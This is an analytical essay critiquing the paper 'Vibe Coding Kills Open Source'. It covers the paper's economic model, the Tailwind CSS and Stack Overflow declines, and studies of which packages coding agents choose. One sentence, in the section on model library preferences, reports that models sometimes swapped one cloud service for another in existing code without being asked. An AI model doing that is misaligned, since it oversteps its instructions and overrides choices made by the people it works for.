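| Cui and colleagues, tasks completed: 26% | 3.0 | 5.2 | 10.0 |
| Demirer and colleagues, commits: 180% | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Demirer and colleagues, projects: 50% | 1.7 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Demirer and colleagues, releases: 30% | 2.6 | 4.6 | 8.8 |

θ must be above 1 for the model's averages to exist, and above σ (1.5) for its long-run result to hold. Commits give values of θ that are mostly too low, but they measure activity, while the model is about usable software. Projects and releases give 3.0 and 4.6 at a 70% share, close to the paper's values. Daniotti's much smaller gain of 3.6%, combined with the 29% share of functions, would give nearly 10.

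Koren and colleagues treat the experimental gains as gains in u itself, which suits a programmer assembling a one-off script better than one developing a package. The same data can also imply a larger u. In the model, u makes packages more useful, and packages are only a third of what goes into new software. For a developer's finished output to rise by 30%, u would have to rise to 1.3³, or about 2.2. At a 70% share, that implies a θ of about 1.5, right at the limit.

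A high θ still makes intuitive sense. An agent and a person get the same functions from a package, and as agents can do more unaided, fewer jobs remain for which direct use is clearly better. So 3 to 4 is a sensible working range for agents, though hardly an estimate. Estimating θ would require giving randomly chosen developers a current agent, measuring what they finish, and recording whether they still opened each package's documentation.

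## Evidence that use rises while contact with projects falls

Koren and colleagues rely mainly on Tailwind CSS, a styling package, and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, to show that AI reduces maintainers' contact with their users. Both cases show a steep decline, but no one knows how many users in either case reach packages through an AI agent. It is therefore hard to judge how much of each decline the paper's mechanism explains.

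### Tailwind CSS

Adam Wathan started Tailwind in 2017 as a free set of ready-made styling rules and built a small company, Tailwind Labs, around it. *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition* (Scott, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 51% of respondents used Tailwind, a larger share than for any rival framework. The company got most of its income from Tailwind Plus, a collection of pre-designed templates and components. Customers paid $300 to $400 once and kept everything.

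Programmers who looked up a forgotten styling rule in Tailwind's online documentation would see paid products such as Tailwind Plus and sometimes buy them. In January 2026 Wathan wrote, in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced, that people had no other way of learning about the products. Traffic to the documentation was down about 40% from early 2023 and revenue was down close to 80%, although Tailwind was growing faster than ever. Koren and colleagues quote these figures beside a chart in which weekly npm downloads of Tailwind rise while Stack Overflow questions about it decline.

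Wathan was replying to someone who wanted the documentation in a format that language models can read easily. The proposal had been open for about six months, and Wathan had not acted on it because it would give people even less reason to visit the site. On Tighten's podcast *AI's Impact on Open Source Funding*, Wathan explained that things that were good for users had become bad for business. The case illustrates the paper's argument, because the change would have made AI-mediated use more productive and the maintainer poorer.

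By then the company's monthly revenue had been dropping by about $15,000 every month, slowly enough that each month seemed to be the lowest point, Wathan said in *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?*, an episode of another podcast, Startups for the Rest of Us. A forecast over the Christmas break showed that within six or seven months the company would be unable to pay its staff, who numbered eight at the peak. The company laid off three of its four engineers.

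The news spread widely and brought in money. PPC Land's *tech giants rush to sponsor tailwind css after devastating layoffs* lists Vercel, Gumroad, Google AI Studio, Lovable and Macroscope among the companies that promised sponsorship on 8 January. Wathan later told Startups for the Rest of Us that sponsorship alone covered the company's expenses, which the layoffs had reduced, but he wasn't sure it would last. Some sponsors had wanted to look good in a story about AI and jobs, and companies tend to cut this kind of spending first.

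In September 2026 Tailwind Labs announced its sale, for an undisclosed sum, to Shopify, an e-commerce company that uses Tailwind heavily. Wathan writes in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* that the team will keep maintaining the package under the same open licence but will sell no paid products to new customers. The business that depended on documentation visits has therefore ended, but the package survives, with Shopify employing its maintainers. This outcome fits the paper's claims about business models better than it fits the paper's title. Few maintainers can expect to find a similar buyer, because few packages have over 110 million installs a week or a founder whose troubles make the news.

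### Why Tailwind's revenue fell further than its traffic

Fewer visits seem to explain only part of the fall in revenue that Wathan reported. If 40% fewer people visit and each visitor spends as much as before, revenue falls by 40%. For revenue to fall by 80%, spending per visitor must also have dropped by about two-thirds (0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2). That drop would have cut revenue by two-thirds even if traffic had held steady. This calculation, which is not in the paper, assumes that the people who stopped visiting were typical. If they were mostly newcomers who had not yet bought anything, the lost visits reduced revenue by more than the calculation suggests.

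Wathan has several explanations for the lower spending. People now ask AI for the designs they used to buy. In early 2023 developers were still discovering Tailwind, but nearly all of them have since heard of it, which hurts a company that sells to each customer only once. Free competitors have also appeared. Wathan told Startups for the Rest of Us that AI explained much of the decline but not necessarily all of it.

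The paper's mechanism accounts only for the part of Tailwind's 80% fall in revenue that came from lost visits. An AI that designs a pricing page also competes with Tailwind's product, and would do so even if every user still read the documentation. A maintainer who sells consulting or hosting may not face that competition, so the 80% figure probably overstates what a typical maintainer would lose through reduced contact alone.

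Other businesses like Tailwind are also struggling. Josh Comeau teaches web development online, and a course he released in 2026 drew only a third as many enrolments as his earlier launches. Learner reports similar declines among Comeau's peers. But as with Tailwind, AI competes with the product itself, because a chatbot can explain web development to a beginner for much less than a course costs.

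The 40% fall in visits understates the loss of contact, because the model depends on contact per user and Tailwind's users were increasing. If the number of users doubled while visits fell by 40%, visits per user fell by 70%. Nobody knows whether it doubled, because automated builds inflate the download counts. Wathan told Tighten that all the AI tools produce code that uses Tailwind. Some of the growth may therefore come from agents installing it for people who never chose it, which is the AI-mediated use that the paper describes. In the download figures, these installs look the same as more frequent automated builds.

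The timing is also awkward for the paper. Tailwind's revenue peaked in early 2023, about two years before Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding". The chatbots of 2023 answered questions about packages, but the programmer usually still chose the package and put the program together. Programmers can evidently lose contact with a project even when no agent chooses the package or assembles the program. The share of code written by AI can therefore understate the loss of contact as well as overstate it, since a programmer may ask a chatbot about a package and then write the code by hand.

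### Stack Overflow

On Stack Overflow, programmers post questions in public and other programmers answer them for free. The number of questions was already falling when agents arrived. The paper's best causal evidence comes from Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), who studied the first six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in activity on Stack Overflow with the change on similar platforms whose users had little access to ChatGPT, such as Russian- and Chinese-language sites. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to those platforms.

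The subtraction removes anything that affected all the platforms alike, such as a seasonal lull. It cannot remove a problem that only Stack Overflow had. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, make this criticism, and they have similar complaints about four other studies, by Xue and colleagues, Gao and Hahn, Burtch and colleagues, and Koonchanok. The estimates are far apart:

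| Study | Where people asked | Comparison | Change after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Stack Overflow | Other websites | −25% |
| Xue and colleagues | Stack Overflow | Within Stack Overflow | −14% |
| Gao and Hahn | 17 Reddit advice communities | Same communities a year earlier | −8.3% |
| Burtch and colleagues | Reddit developer communities | Same communities a year earlier | No decline |
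| Koonchanok | One test-preparation community | None | No decline, and a rise in one category |
| Ibrahim and Zaki | 26 Reddit advice communities | 90 Reddit hobby communities, same months | +5.1% |

An earlier version of the study by Xue and colleagues had put the fall on Stack Overflow at only 2.6%.

Ibrahim and Zaki chose hobby communities such as knitting and houseplants for comparison because their members mostly post projects and photographs, which a chatbot can't replace. They compared December 2022 to May 2023 with the same months a year earlier. Their estimated increase of 5.1% is not distinguishable from zero, but it rules out a decline of more than 3.4%. They also checked whether AI-written posts were hiding a decline in human ones. Using detection software, they found too few to hide even the smallest decline that earlier studies of Reddit had reported.

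Their most useful step was to repeat the calculation for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when it should have shown no effect. It often showed effects as large as the published ones, because some kinds of community were already shrinking relative to others. For example, posts in communities for idle curiosity fell by 18.3% relative to the hobby communities after ChatGPT, but they had already been falling by about 18% a year. The Stack Overflow estimate, a decline of 25% in six months, is faster than that, so an existing trend of this size could explain some of it but probably not all.

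The decline since then is much harder to attribute to drift. Stack Overflow received more than 100,000 questions a month just before ChatGPT and fewer than 1,500 in June 2026, according to Learner. There would still have been about 13,000 if questions had kept falling by 25% every six months, or about 50,000 if they had drifted down by 18% a year. The actual decline averaged about 45% every six months. AI is the obvious explanation, although the forum's decline also discourages people from asking, since the proportion of questions that get a response has halved from around 80%.

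This collapse makes the paper's Tailwind chart weaker evidence. When people stop using a site, questions about nearly every package on it become rarer, including packages whose users still talk to the maintainers elsewhere. The chart would be more informative if it showed Tailwind questions as a share of all questions on the site.

It is also unclear what maintainers lose when Stack Overflow declines. The site does not pay them. Those who answered questions there gained some reputation and learned which parts of a package people found confusing. But other people answered many of the questions, which saved maintainers work. If a chatbot now answers them, a maintainer may lose visibility without having any more work. The decline is strong evidence that programmers ask each other for help in public less often, but only indirect evidence about maintainers' rewards.

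Burtch and colleagues found that Reddit's developer communities did not shrink, which suggests a limit to the decline. They attribute this to people going there for recognition and shared experience as well as facts. Open-source projects offer both kinds of contact, but their documentation pages offer mostly facts. A project that earns its money through documentation therefore has more to lose than one whose users enjoy each other's company.

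### Contributors after a project adopts an agent

Several studies from 2026 look at people who take part in projects, a much smaller group than those who read the documentation. The largest, *Augmentation with Dilution* (Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek, 2026), followed 11,097 GitHub repositories from January 2023 to May 2026. Projects adopted AI coding agents at different times, so the study could compare those that had adopted with those that had not. It used a version of difference-in-differences designed for staggered adoption, which avoids treating early adopters as an unaffected comparison group for late ones.

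Adoption had no clear effect on the number of human contributors. The estimate was 0.014, with a p-value of 0.224, which means that chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about 22% of the time. But human contributors' "density", or relative share of participation, fell by 0.019 (p = 0.002) as pull requests from agents accumulated. The share of newcomers fell by 3.7 percentage points immediately after adoption and stayed down. Review depth, a measure of how much reviewing goes into a change, rose by 5.3%.

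A group's share of pull requests can fall even if everyone in it stays and does the same work. If people open 100 pull requests a month and agents begin to add 10 more, the human share drops from 100% to 91%. The newcomers' share seems to have fallen too far for this dilution to be the only reason, at least if both figures are shares of the same total. Dilution that shrinks the human share by about 2% would take at most about 2 points off the newcomers' share. Regular contributors who do more with the help of agents could account for the rest.

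Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) counted newcomers directly in *Decoupling Code Complexity from Newcomer Participation*, and their results fit this reading. They used the first appearance of an agent's configuration file to identify 1,888 projects that had adopted an agent. Their main analysis compared the 603 projects that had a genuine period before adoption with similar projects that had not adopted an agent. The code became somewhat more complex after adoption, by about 11% on one measure for Python, but the number of newcomers did not fall significantly, and newcomers were as likely as before to stay.

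Evidence on issues and pull requests is mixed. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) reports no reliable change in the number of issues or pull requests opened after a project adopted AI, though issues took substantially longer to resolve. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026), the number of issues fell at first and then rebounded sharply, while regular contributors submitted 6.91% more pull requests a week than expected. Some kinds of contact are therefore increasing. But the model depends on contact that rewards the maintainer, and a pull request that an agent wrote in a minute may take more effort to review than it is worth.

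*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that pull requests made without AI had become less common since June 2025. This appears more favourable to *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, but the decline could reflect regular contributors who started using agents and so moved from the human-only count to the AI-assisted one. The two groups also differed greatly in size, with about 24,000 people making the human-only pull requests and 1,797 making the AI-assisted ones.

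Zhang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues measure what happens when a project's own developers adopt an agent. Koren and colleagues address what happens when its users do, and users can adopt agents whether or not the project does. The findings of no decline therefore don't refute Koren and colleagues. If agents had halved the number of people who contact open-source projects everywhere, projects with and without agents would both have lost half, and these comparisons would show no effect. The studies are evidence against a different fear, that agents inside a project push its human contributors out.

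### What would separate the explanations

Tailwind's sales records could show how much of its loss came from competition with AI. If people were generating designs instead of buying them, sales per visitor should have fallen most for simple components that a model produces easily. If the market was saturated, the decline should be concentrated among new customers and should have begun regardless of whether models could produce the components. Figures from packages whose makers sell hosting would also help, because a chatbot can't replace a server. If their documentation traffic fell while revenue per visitor held steady, that would separate the effect of lost contact from the effect of competition with AI.

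It would also help to measure use by counting the public projects that list a package as a dependency. This would remove the effect of repeated automated builds, though it would still include projects that an agent created and nobody ever ran. Koren's group tried a different approach in a later experiment with six coding models. Learner reports that packages the models often recommended gained many downloads without the engagement that usually sustains maintainers.

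The most informative test would probably apply the Stack Overflow design to documentation. Web servers can record roughly where visitors come from, so a project could compare visits from countries with and without easy access to the leading AI models. Both groups would be reading about the same package, with the same faults and competitors. If AI caused the decline, traffic should have fallen faster where people could use it. The best years to study would be 2023 and 2024, because capable open models have since become available almost everywhere. Maintainers would need to have kept their logs from those years.

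## What happens when income depends on direct contact

No study has measured how much contact a typical open-source project has lost to AI, so Koren and colleagues work out the long-run effect from an assumption. They assume that the reward per user falls in step with direct use:

Reward per user: π = π̄ × (1 − v)

Here π̄ is the reward before AI, and v is the share of users who reach packages through an agent. Users who switch to an agent stop contributing to the reward, and the rest contribute as much as before. If 70% of users switch, maintainers lose 70% of their reward.

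Koren and colleagues call income that depends on direct contact the traditional business model. The people who keep reading a project's documentation may be its keenest users, who also file the good bug reports. If so, maintainers who lost the other 70% of readers would lose less than 70% of the reward. They could also lose more, as Tailwind did when its revenue fell further than its traffic. The rule that reward falls in proportion to contact only makes sense where income comes from attention, which is why Whitacre (2026), in *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money*, accepts it for companies like Tailwind Labs but not for open source as a whole.

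### From less reward to fewer packages

Theorem 3, the long-run result, follows from putting this smaller reward into the formulas for the market before AI. The number of released packages is proportional to the total reward, so when v = 70%, the number of packages falls by 70%.

With fewer packages, users are less likely to find one that suits them. Welfare depends on variety to the power 1/σ. At the preferred value of σ this exponent is 2/3, so the loss of variety alone would leave users with 0.3^(2/3), or 45%, of their original welfare. If θ is 3, agents make each package 1.49 times as useful, which raises the figure to 67%. Users are therefore a third worse off before developers respond to the change in development costs.

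The less useful stock of packages also makes new software more expensive to build, even with an agent's help. Fewer people start projects, competition for users weakens, average quality slips, and building gets slightly more expensive again. The loop settles at the following levels, relative to the market before AI, where d stands for 1/σ − 1/θ:

Projects started: (1 − v)^(1 + βγd/(γ − β))

Packages released: 1 − v

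Average quality: (1 − v)^(βd/(γ − β))

User welfare: (1 − v)^(γd/(γ − β))

At the preferred values and θ = 3, d is 1/3 and the four exponents are 1.125, 1, 0.042 and 0.375.

In the running example, the total reward drops from 100 to 30. Developers start about 6.5 projects instead of 25 and release 1.5 instead of 5. They spend 15 on development and 15 on release, so they still break even. The cost of developing a project rises from 2 to 2.32, although agents would have cut it by 12% if the stock of packages had stayed the same. Average quality falls from 2.71 to 2.58, and user welfare falls by 36%.

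The next table gives the same results for other values. They all follow from the paper's formulas, but the paper reports none of them.

| AI-mediated share | θ | Projects started | Packages released | Average quality | User welfare | Development cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | −33% | −30% | −1% | −13% | +5% |
| 70% | 3 | −74% | −70% | −5% | −36% | +16% |
| 70% | 4 | −75% | −70% | −6% | −43% | +21% |
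| 90% | 3 | −93% | −90% | −9% | −58% | +33% |
| 70% | 1.2 | −68% | −70% | +3% | +25% | −7% |

Koren and colleagues assume the 70% share to illustrate their formulas, and nobody has measured v for any package. Since the results depend heavily on v, the 36% loss of welfare shouldn't be read as a forecast.

Lost reward affects the number of projects started much more than AI's productivity gain does. The fall in reward alone would cut the number from 25 to about 5.6. The productivity gain raises that by 16%, to 6.5, which recovers only about one of the roughly 19 lost projects.

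Koren and colleagues also warn that the decline could be rapid, because the feedback loop that magnified the growth of open source would magnify its contraction. At their preferred values, the loop has little effect. Developers start 74% fewer projects and users lose 36%, compared with 70% and 33% if existing software played no part in making new software (β = 0). At the paper's upper bound of β = 2/3, the losses are 79% and 40%. They write that a small β makes open source collapse faster, but their formula implies the opposite. A larger β increases developers' benefit from agents, but it also increases their exposure to the shrinking stock of packages, and the second effect is larger.

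### Why θ has to be larger than σ

Koren and colleagues assume that direct and AI-mediated use of one package are closer substitutes than two different packages are, so θ is larger than σ. Without this assumption, the result for users reverses.

When v rises, the loss of variety multiplies welfare by (1 − v)^(1/σ) and the productivity gain multiplies it by (1 − v)^(−1/θ). Together they multiply welfare by (1 − v)^(1/σ − 1/θ). At every level of adoption, AI therefore lowers welfare if θ is larger than σ, raises it if θ is smaller, and leaves it unchanged if the two are equal.

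When θ is high, people switch to an agent for a small advantage. A user who barely prefers the agent gains almost nothing by switching, but the maintainer loses all the reward that user would have provided. When σ is low, packages are poor substitutes for each other, so users suffer more when some packages disappear. When both are true, people lose a lot of variety in exchange for a little convenience, though none of them chose that trade.

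The paper's introduction instead attributes the fall in welfare to developers of new packages, who ignore the users they take from existing ones. This is unlikely to be the cause, because packages took users from each other in the same way before AI. The new problem is that users ignore what their choice of agent costs maintainers.

The last row of the table, where θ = 1.2, violates the assumption. Agents would make each package 2.7 times as useful, and users would be 25% better off despite having 70% fewer packages. Developers would still start 68% fewer projects. Entry falls for any θ above 1, the lowest value the model allows. Whether θ exceeds σ determines whether users lose, but open source shrinks either way if reward falls in step with direct use.

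The model's predictions are hard to believe when agents become very good. If an agent is ten times as productive as direct use and θ = 3, 99.9% of users would choose it, and they would end up with 7.5% of their original welfare. The model assumes that every user must pick a package that some developer chose to release, but an agent that capable could write many of the missing packages itself. Koren told Practical AI that agents might eventually need only a few core libraries, though people would have to maintain those very well. The theorem is therefore more believable for moderate adoption than for the near-total adoption at which it predicts collapse.

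### Does the quality threshold rise or fall?

According to the paper's introduction, AI-mediated use raises the quality threshold for release, but Theorem 3 implies that the threshold falls. Average quality is a fixed multiple of the threshold, so it falls by the same percentage. In the running example, the threshold drops from 1.71 to 1.63, and developers release 23% of their projects instead of 20%.

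The introduction's claim would be right for an earlier stage, when the reward has fallen but developers have not yet cut back on new projects. With 25 projects under way and a total reward of only 30, the threshold would rise to 2.55 and developers would release 1.5 of the 25. Once they start fewer projects, competition for users eases and the threshold falls to slightly below its original level.

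At that earlier stage, users would have 70% fewer packages, but the average package would be 49% better. With the help of agents, users would be exactly as well off as before AI, though the exact match is a coincidence of the preferred values. All of the 36% loss in the example therefore comes from projects that nobody starts. The theorem compares only two resting points, so it doesn't show how long the loss takes to appear. Contented users in the first few years of AI agents are therefore weak evidence against the paper.

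### If AI brings in more users

The model keeps the number of users fixed. This seems a strange choice for a technology that lets people who can't program make software.

The paper's formulas can account for a larger number of users, because the total reward is the reward per user multiplied by the number of users. At v = 70% and θ = 3, developers would start as many projects as before if AI multiplied the number of users by 2.96. Each user would be as well off as before with only about 1.8 times as many users. There would still be 45% fewer packages in that case, but the benefit of using agents would offset the smaller choice.

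Both figures hold only if 30% of the larger group still deal with projects directly, which is doubtful because people who can't program are the least likely to read a package's documentation. If every newcomer uses an agent, the reward does not rise, no matter how many arrive.

The same reasoning can also favor maintainers. Suppose 100 people continue to use packages directly, while 233 newcomers arrive with agents. The AI-mediated share is then 70%, but maintainers have lost nothing. Theorem 3 would predict a collapse here only because it treats all AI-mediated users as former direct users. The total reward depends on how many people still deal with projects, which can't be determined from v alone.

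Total visits to Tailwind's documentation fell by 40%. If the number of users doubled over the same period, and the same happened to other packages, the formulas imply that developers would start 39% fewer projects but each user would be 7% better off.

GitHub's annual report, Octoverse, shows how a share can fall while the number behind it grows. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. Agents accounted for 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. These figures imply that pull requests without a detected agent also increased, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million, even as their share fell from 83% to below 60%. Some of them surely came from agents that GitHub failed to detect, and pull requests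 are a poor proxy for visits to a package's website. Still, the 40% figure does not show that human activity fell by 40%.

GitHub's commit totals don't show whether AI has tripled the number of users. GitHub counted 34.3 billion commits in the year to September 2026, 2.7 times the previous year's 12.9 billion, but one person with an AI agent can produce thousands of commits. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) also points out that such totals measure activity, not whether the software is good or useful.

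Demirer and colleagues took the flat use of new apps as a sign that AI had not expanded that market. Their evidence covers people who use finished apps, whereas the users in the open-source model are mostly people building software. Their data leave out internal company software and scripts made for a single job, which never reach an app store. It seems plausible that the number of programs built with open-source packages has tripled by late 2026, but much less plausible that documentation has gained enough new readers to replace the ones who left.

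### If AI makes developers' own work cheaper

In the model, agents reduce development costs only by making existing packages more useful, while the cost of human labour, κ, stays the same. This is another strong assumption about tools that write most of the code.

By the paper's formulas, κ would have to fall by about 84% to restore the original number of new projects at v = 70% and θ = 3. In the running example, developing a project would then cost 0.60 instead of 2, and developers would again start 25 projects. User welfare would also return to its original level, but variety would not, because it depends on the reward and the sharing cost but not on the cost of labour. Developers would still release only 1.5 packages instead of 5, though these would be 49% better on average than before AI.

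Koren said on the podcast that a software engineer has three jobs: understanding what users need, designing the system and writing the code. He considered writing the code essentially automated, and said he now writes practically no code in his own research. If coding takes up two-thirds of developers' effort, as the paper estimates for writing and optimising code together, automating it completely would cut κ by 67%. Developers would then start 41% fewer projects than before AI, and users would be 16% worse off. For κ to fall by 84%, agents would also have to take over about half of the remaining work.

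Koren expects a limit because human attention is scarce. Someone has to tell the agent what to build and check what it produces, and time spent on one project can't be spent on another. He also pointed out that scarce things become more expensive. If agents make an hour of a good designer's time more productive, that hour may cost more, which would raise κ instead of lowering it.

The available measurements are well short of 84%. Demirer and colleagues measured a 50% rise in projects, but part of that would come from packages being easier to use, which the model already includes. The rest corresponds to a fall in κ of about a third. According to the formulas, developers would then start 65% fewer projects and users would lose 30%, compared with 74% and 36% if labour costs did not change.

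Those data end in early 2026, and agents have improved since. Willison considers November 2025 the point when coding agents became reliable enough for engineers' daily work, and October 2026 a similar turning point for making computer games by vibe coding. Even in Demirer and colleagues' data, autonomous agents raised pull requests by 72%, compared with 34% for commits, which suggests that they do more than speed up typing. But people still have to review the results, and the agents' pull requests are not especially easy to review. According to Rojas, about 87% of them change more than one file, compared with 79% of pull requests without a detected agent.

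A fall of 84% by the end of 2026 looks possible for simple websites, which Koren thinks AI can already build almost entirely by itself, but unlikely for a database or a cryptography library, where writing the code was never most of the work.

The sharing cost, τ, may be more important. Koren told Practical AI that AI makes it easier to choose a licence, upload a project and write its documentation, which would probably lead to more open-source packages. Theorem 3 does not include this effect. If τ fell by 70%, variety and user welfare would return to their original levels, although developers would still start 70% fewer projects and release weaker ones. If AI halved both τ and κ, users would be only 2% worse off than before AI. However, τ also includes upkeep, which may not fall if maintainers have more contributions to review.

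Several changes that each seem modest can together reverse the result for users. Suppose the number of users grows by half, 70% of them use agents, and κ and τ both fall by a third. Users would then be 11% better off than before AI, while developers would start 39% fewer projects and release 32% fewer packages. The prediction that open source will shrink is therefore more robust than the prediction that users will be worse off.

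Even the first prediction has yet to show up in the totals. Under Theorem 3, developers would start 44% fewer projects in the long run at an AI-mediated share of 40%. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new public projects on GitHub grew roughly linearly from 2019 to 2024, then accelerated in early 2025. Contributions to public open-source projects more than doubled in the year to September 2026, to 2.5 billion. Developers may not have adjusted yet, or lower costs may be outweighing the lost reward. The totals are also inconclusive because they include a lot of software that nobody else will ever use.

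### What Koren and colleagues leave out

The limitations section of "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" mentions several simplifications, but not the fixed number of users or the fixed cost of labour.

The model assumes that each package has a single developer. Koren and colleagues think that larger teams would soften the decline only slightly. The model includes one network effect, which is that existing software makes new software easier to build. It leaves out others, such as the tendency of a package with many users to attract more contributors and tutorials. Koren and colleagues warn that including these effects could speed up the decline, which is reasonable if the effects depend on direct contact. If AI models learn a popular package from the code that uses it, the effects might survive for that package and weaken for its smaller rivals.

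The model also treats direct and AI-mediated use as substitutes that provide the same functions. Koren and colleagues argue that how someone imports a package is unlikely to affect how well it works, though they accept that an AI may overlook parts of a large package because it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. It would matter more for maintainers if an agent introduced someone to a package that they later read about, reported faults in or paid for. The two kinds of use would then partly support each other, and the reward would fall by less than v.

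Businesses that sell software to large organisations are also left out. They can charge for access directly, so they do not need people to discover a product while reading documentation. Koren and colleagues cite a market report in which large enterprises accounted for more than 69% of the revenue from open-source services in 2022. This suggests that much of the money around open source comes from customers with contracts, but it does not show how much reaches package maintainers, many of whom work for other employers or have none.

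Finally, the model does not distinguish infrastructure packages, which few people look up, from applications that people choose and read about for themselves. A package that never had many visitors has little engagement to lose. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that such differences could mean some packages gain and others lose, even if users as a whole end up worse off.

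## Which packages coding models choose, and what that means for new projects

There are two arguments that AI agents are bad for new projects. Koren and colleagues argue that agents shrink the reward for every project, so developers start fewer of them. In their model, agents don't favour particular packages and packages have no ages, so a new package attracts as many users as an old one of the same quality. This argument leads to the question 404 Media asks in the subheading of *Vibe Coding Is Killing Open Source Software, Researchers Argue*: who will produce the next Linux if the maintainers of small projects give up?

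The other argument is that agents stick to packages that appeared often in their training data, so people never hear about new ones. Hackaday, a website for hardware enthusiasts, made this argument in its article about the paper, saying that vibe coding replaces the usual way of selecting libraries with "whatever was most prevalent in the LLM's training data".

In the model, AI reduces the number of packages but doesn't change how users are distributed among those that remain. If agents favour familiar packages, however, the most popular ones should gain users at the expense of the rest.

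Favouritism also matters less for maintainers' income than one might expect. Where that income depends on direct contact with users, a maintainer earns nothing from users who arrive through an agent, and so loses no income when the agent picks a rival. Being unfamiliar to agents can even raise a maintainer's income. Suppose agents are half as productive with a new package as with its established rivals, and 70% of the rivals' users reach them through agents. With θ = 3, the paper's formulas give the new package 38% fewer users than an equally good rival but 61% more direct users, and therefore 61% more income. The paper does not report this case, because it assumes that agents handle every package equally well. Wathan followed similar logic in not making Tailwind's documentation easier for language models to read.

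However, people in the model know about every package before they decide how to use one. In practice, someone who asks an agent for a calendar may never learn that the new calendar package exists. Favouritism would also hurt maintainers more if they benefited from AI-mediated use, for example because a high download count impressed a sponsor.

### The experiment with six coding models

Learner reports that in later experiments by Koren's group, the packages that six coding models often recommended had large increases in downloads but no matching rise in engagement.

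This is the closest anyone has come to testing the paper's mechanism across many packages, but Learner's short account leaves out most of the details needed to judge it. Learner does not name the models or give the prompts, and does not say how often a model had to recommend a package for the researchers to count it, how much downloads rose, or what the researchers measured as engagement.

The result also depends on what the researchers compared, because they could choose what to ask the models but presumably not which packages the models would recommend. Models may well recommend packages that were already growing, and downloads of those packages would have risen even if nobody had followed the advice.

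A package can also have many downloads and little engagement without AI being the cause. *ADK Arena* (2026), a comparison of toolkits for building AI agents, found that Anthropic's toolkit had 103.8 million downloads a month but only 3,300 stars, which it attributes to the many other packages that depend on the toolkit. MetaGPT had 67,500 stars but only 42,000 downloads, which *ADK Arena* attributes to academics who copy it for experiments but rarely install it. To make the six-model result convincing, a study would therefore have to compare each package with its own past, or with similar packages that the models ignored.

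### How narrow the models' choices are

Tests of language models without agent tools give some support to Hackaday's claim. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) used Stack Overflow questions and found that the typical recommended library was more than seven years old. The median library had 6,962 stars, and 1,140 other projects depended on it. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that models also tended to choose established libraries when writing Python code. Closed models varied their choices more than open models, which kept using the same few libraries.

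Part of that difference may come from temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The default was 1.0 for the closed models and 0.6 to 0.7 for the open ones. So a narrow set of choices does not necessarily reflect narrow training data.

*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models overlooked less popular libraries that did the same job. In another study it cites, models sometimes replaced one cloud service with another in existing code without being asked. This is more worrying than recommending a popular library, because it overrides a choice a person has already made.

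However, these results don't show that models choose more narrowly than people do. Programmers also like old, popular packages, often for good reasons. A Hackaday reader replied that anyone searching without AI would end up with whatever was most prominent on Google.

Agents working in real projects appear to use a much wider range of libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests that five coding agents had written for projects with more than 100 stars. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries. Twist and Zhang contrast this variety with the narrow preferences in earlier tests, and suggest that the agents chose more widely because they could see the whole project.

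I would put more weight on a different explanation.

Of the 26,760 pull requests, 5,823 imported an external library, but only 345 added a new dependency to the project. In most cases, then, the agents imported packages that the project already had and that a person had probably chosen, so the variety of imports reflects the projects more than the agents' preferences.

The new dependencies are better evidence, and they were varied too. The agents added dependencies 2,128 times, using 1,119 different packages. For Python, the ten most frequently added packages accounted for only about 14% of additions. Much of this variety came from a few pull requests that set up entire projects, so it may not be typical of how agents choose.

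Other tests use open questions. For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 prompts in real projects, such as a request to add a database, without naming any tool. In some categories, the agent chose the same tool almost every time. According to the results listed in Amplifying's *Tech Directory*, GitHub Actions received 93.8% of the picks for automated building and testing, and Stripe received 91.4% of those for payments. Both are commercial services that were already dominant among human programmers, so these categories provide little evidence about open-source packages.

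Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a later test of Anthropic's Claude Fable, found that the model strongly favors certain tools, but not simply the ones that have been around longest, which contradicts the simplest version of Hackaday's claim. LaunchDarkly, a well-known service for switching features on and off, was not the main pick in any of 761 responses, and PostHog was the top pick in that category. Among JavaScript packages for working with databases, Drizzle beat the older Prisma by 13 to 1. The top pick also changed with the type of project in 13 of the 20 categories.

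Such preferences could allow a better version of the six-model experiment. When a new model chooses a different package for a job than its predecessor did, researchers could compare both packages' downloads and bug reports before and after the model's release. If Koren's group is right, downloads should shift to the newly chosen package while bug reports from people barely change.

### Packages that are newer than the training data

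A model cannot learn from its training data about a package that appeared later, but it can find one through a web search or use one that a person names. It may still use the package badly. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) tested six models and found that the same model could write much better code with one library than with a competing one. It warns that this could push users towards the libraries that models handle well and make the market more concentrated.

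In that case, an agent that avoids a new package may be making a sensible choice, at least for its user. But the choice reinforces itself, because when fewer people use the package, there is less public code that uses it for the next model to train on.

Some projects now publish a file called llms.txt, which lists a website's pages in a form that language models can easily read. Amplifying has one for its own research. The file should help an agent that is already visiting the site, but it is less clear why it would lead an agent to consider the package. Web search and tools that look up current documentation might do more, though search results also favour sites that are already prominent. No published study appears to have measured whether any of these methods affects which packages agents choose.

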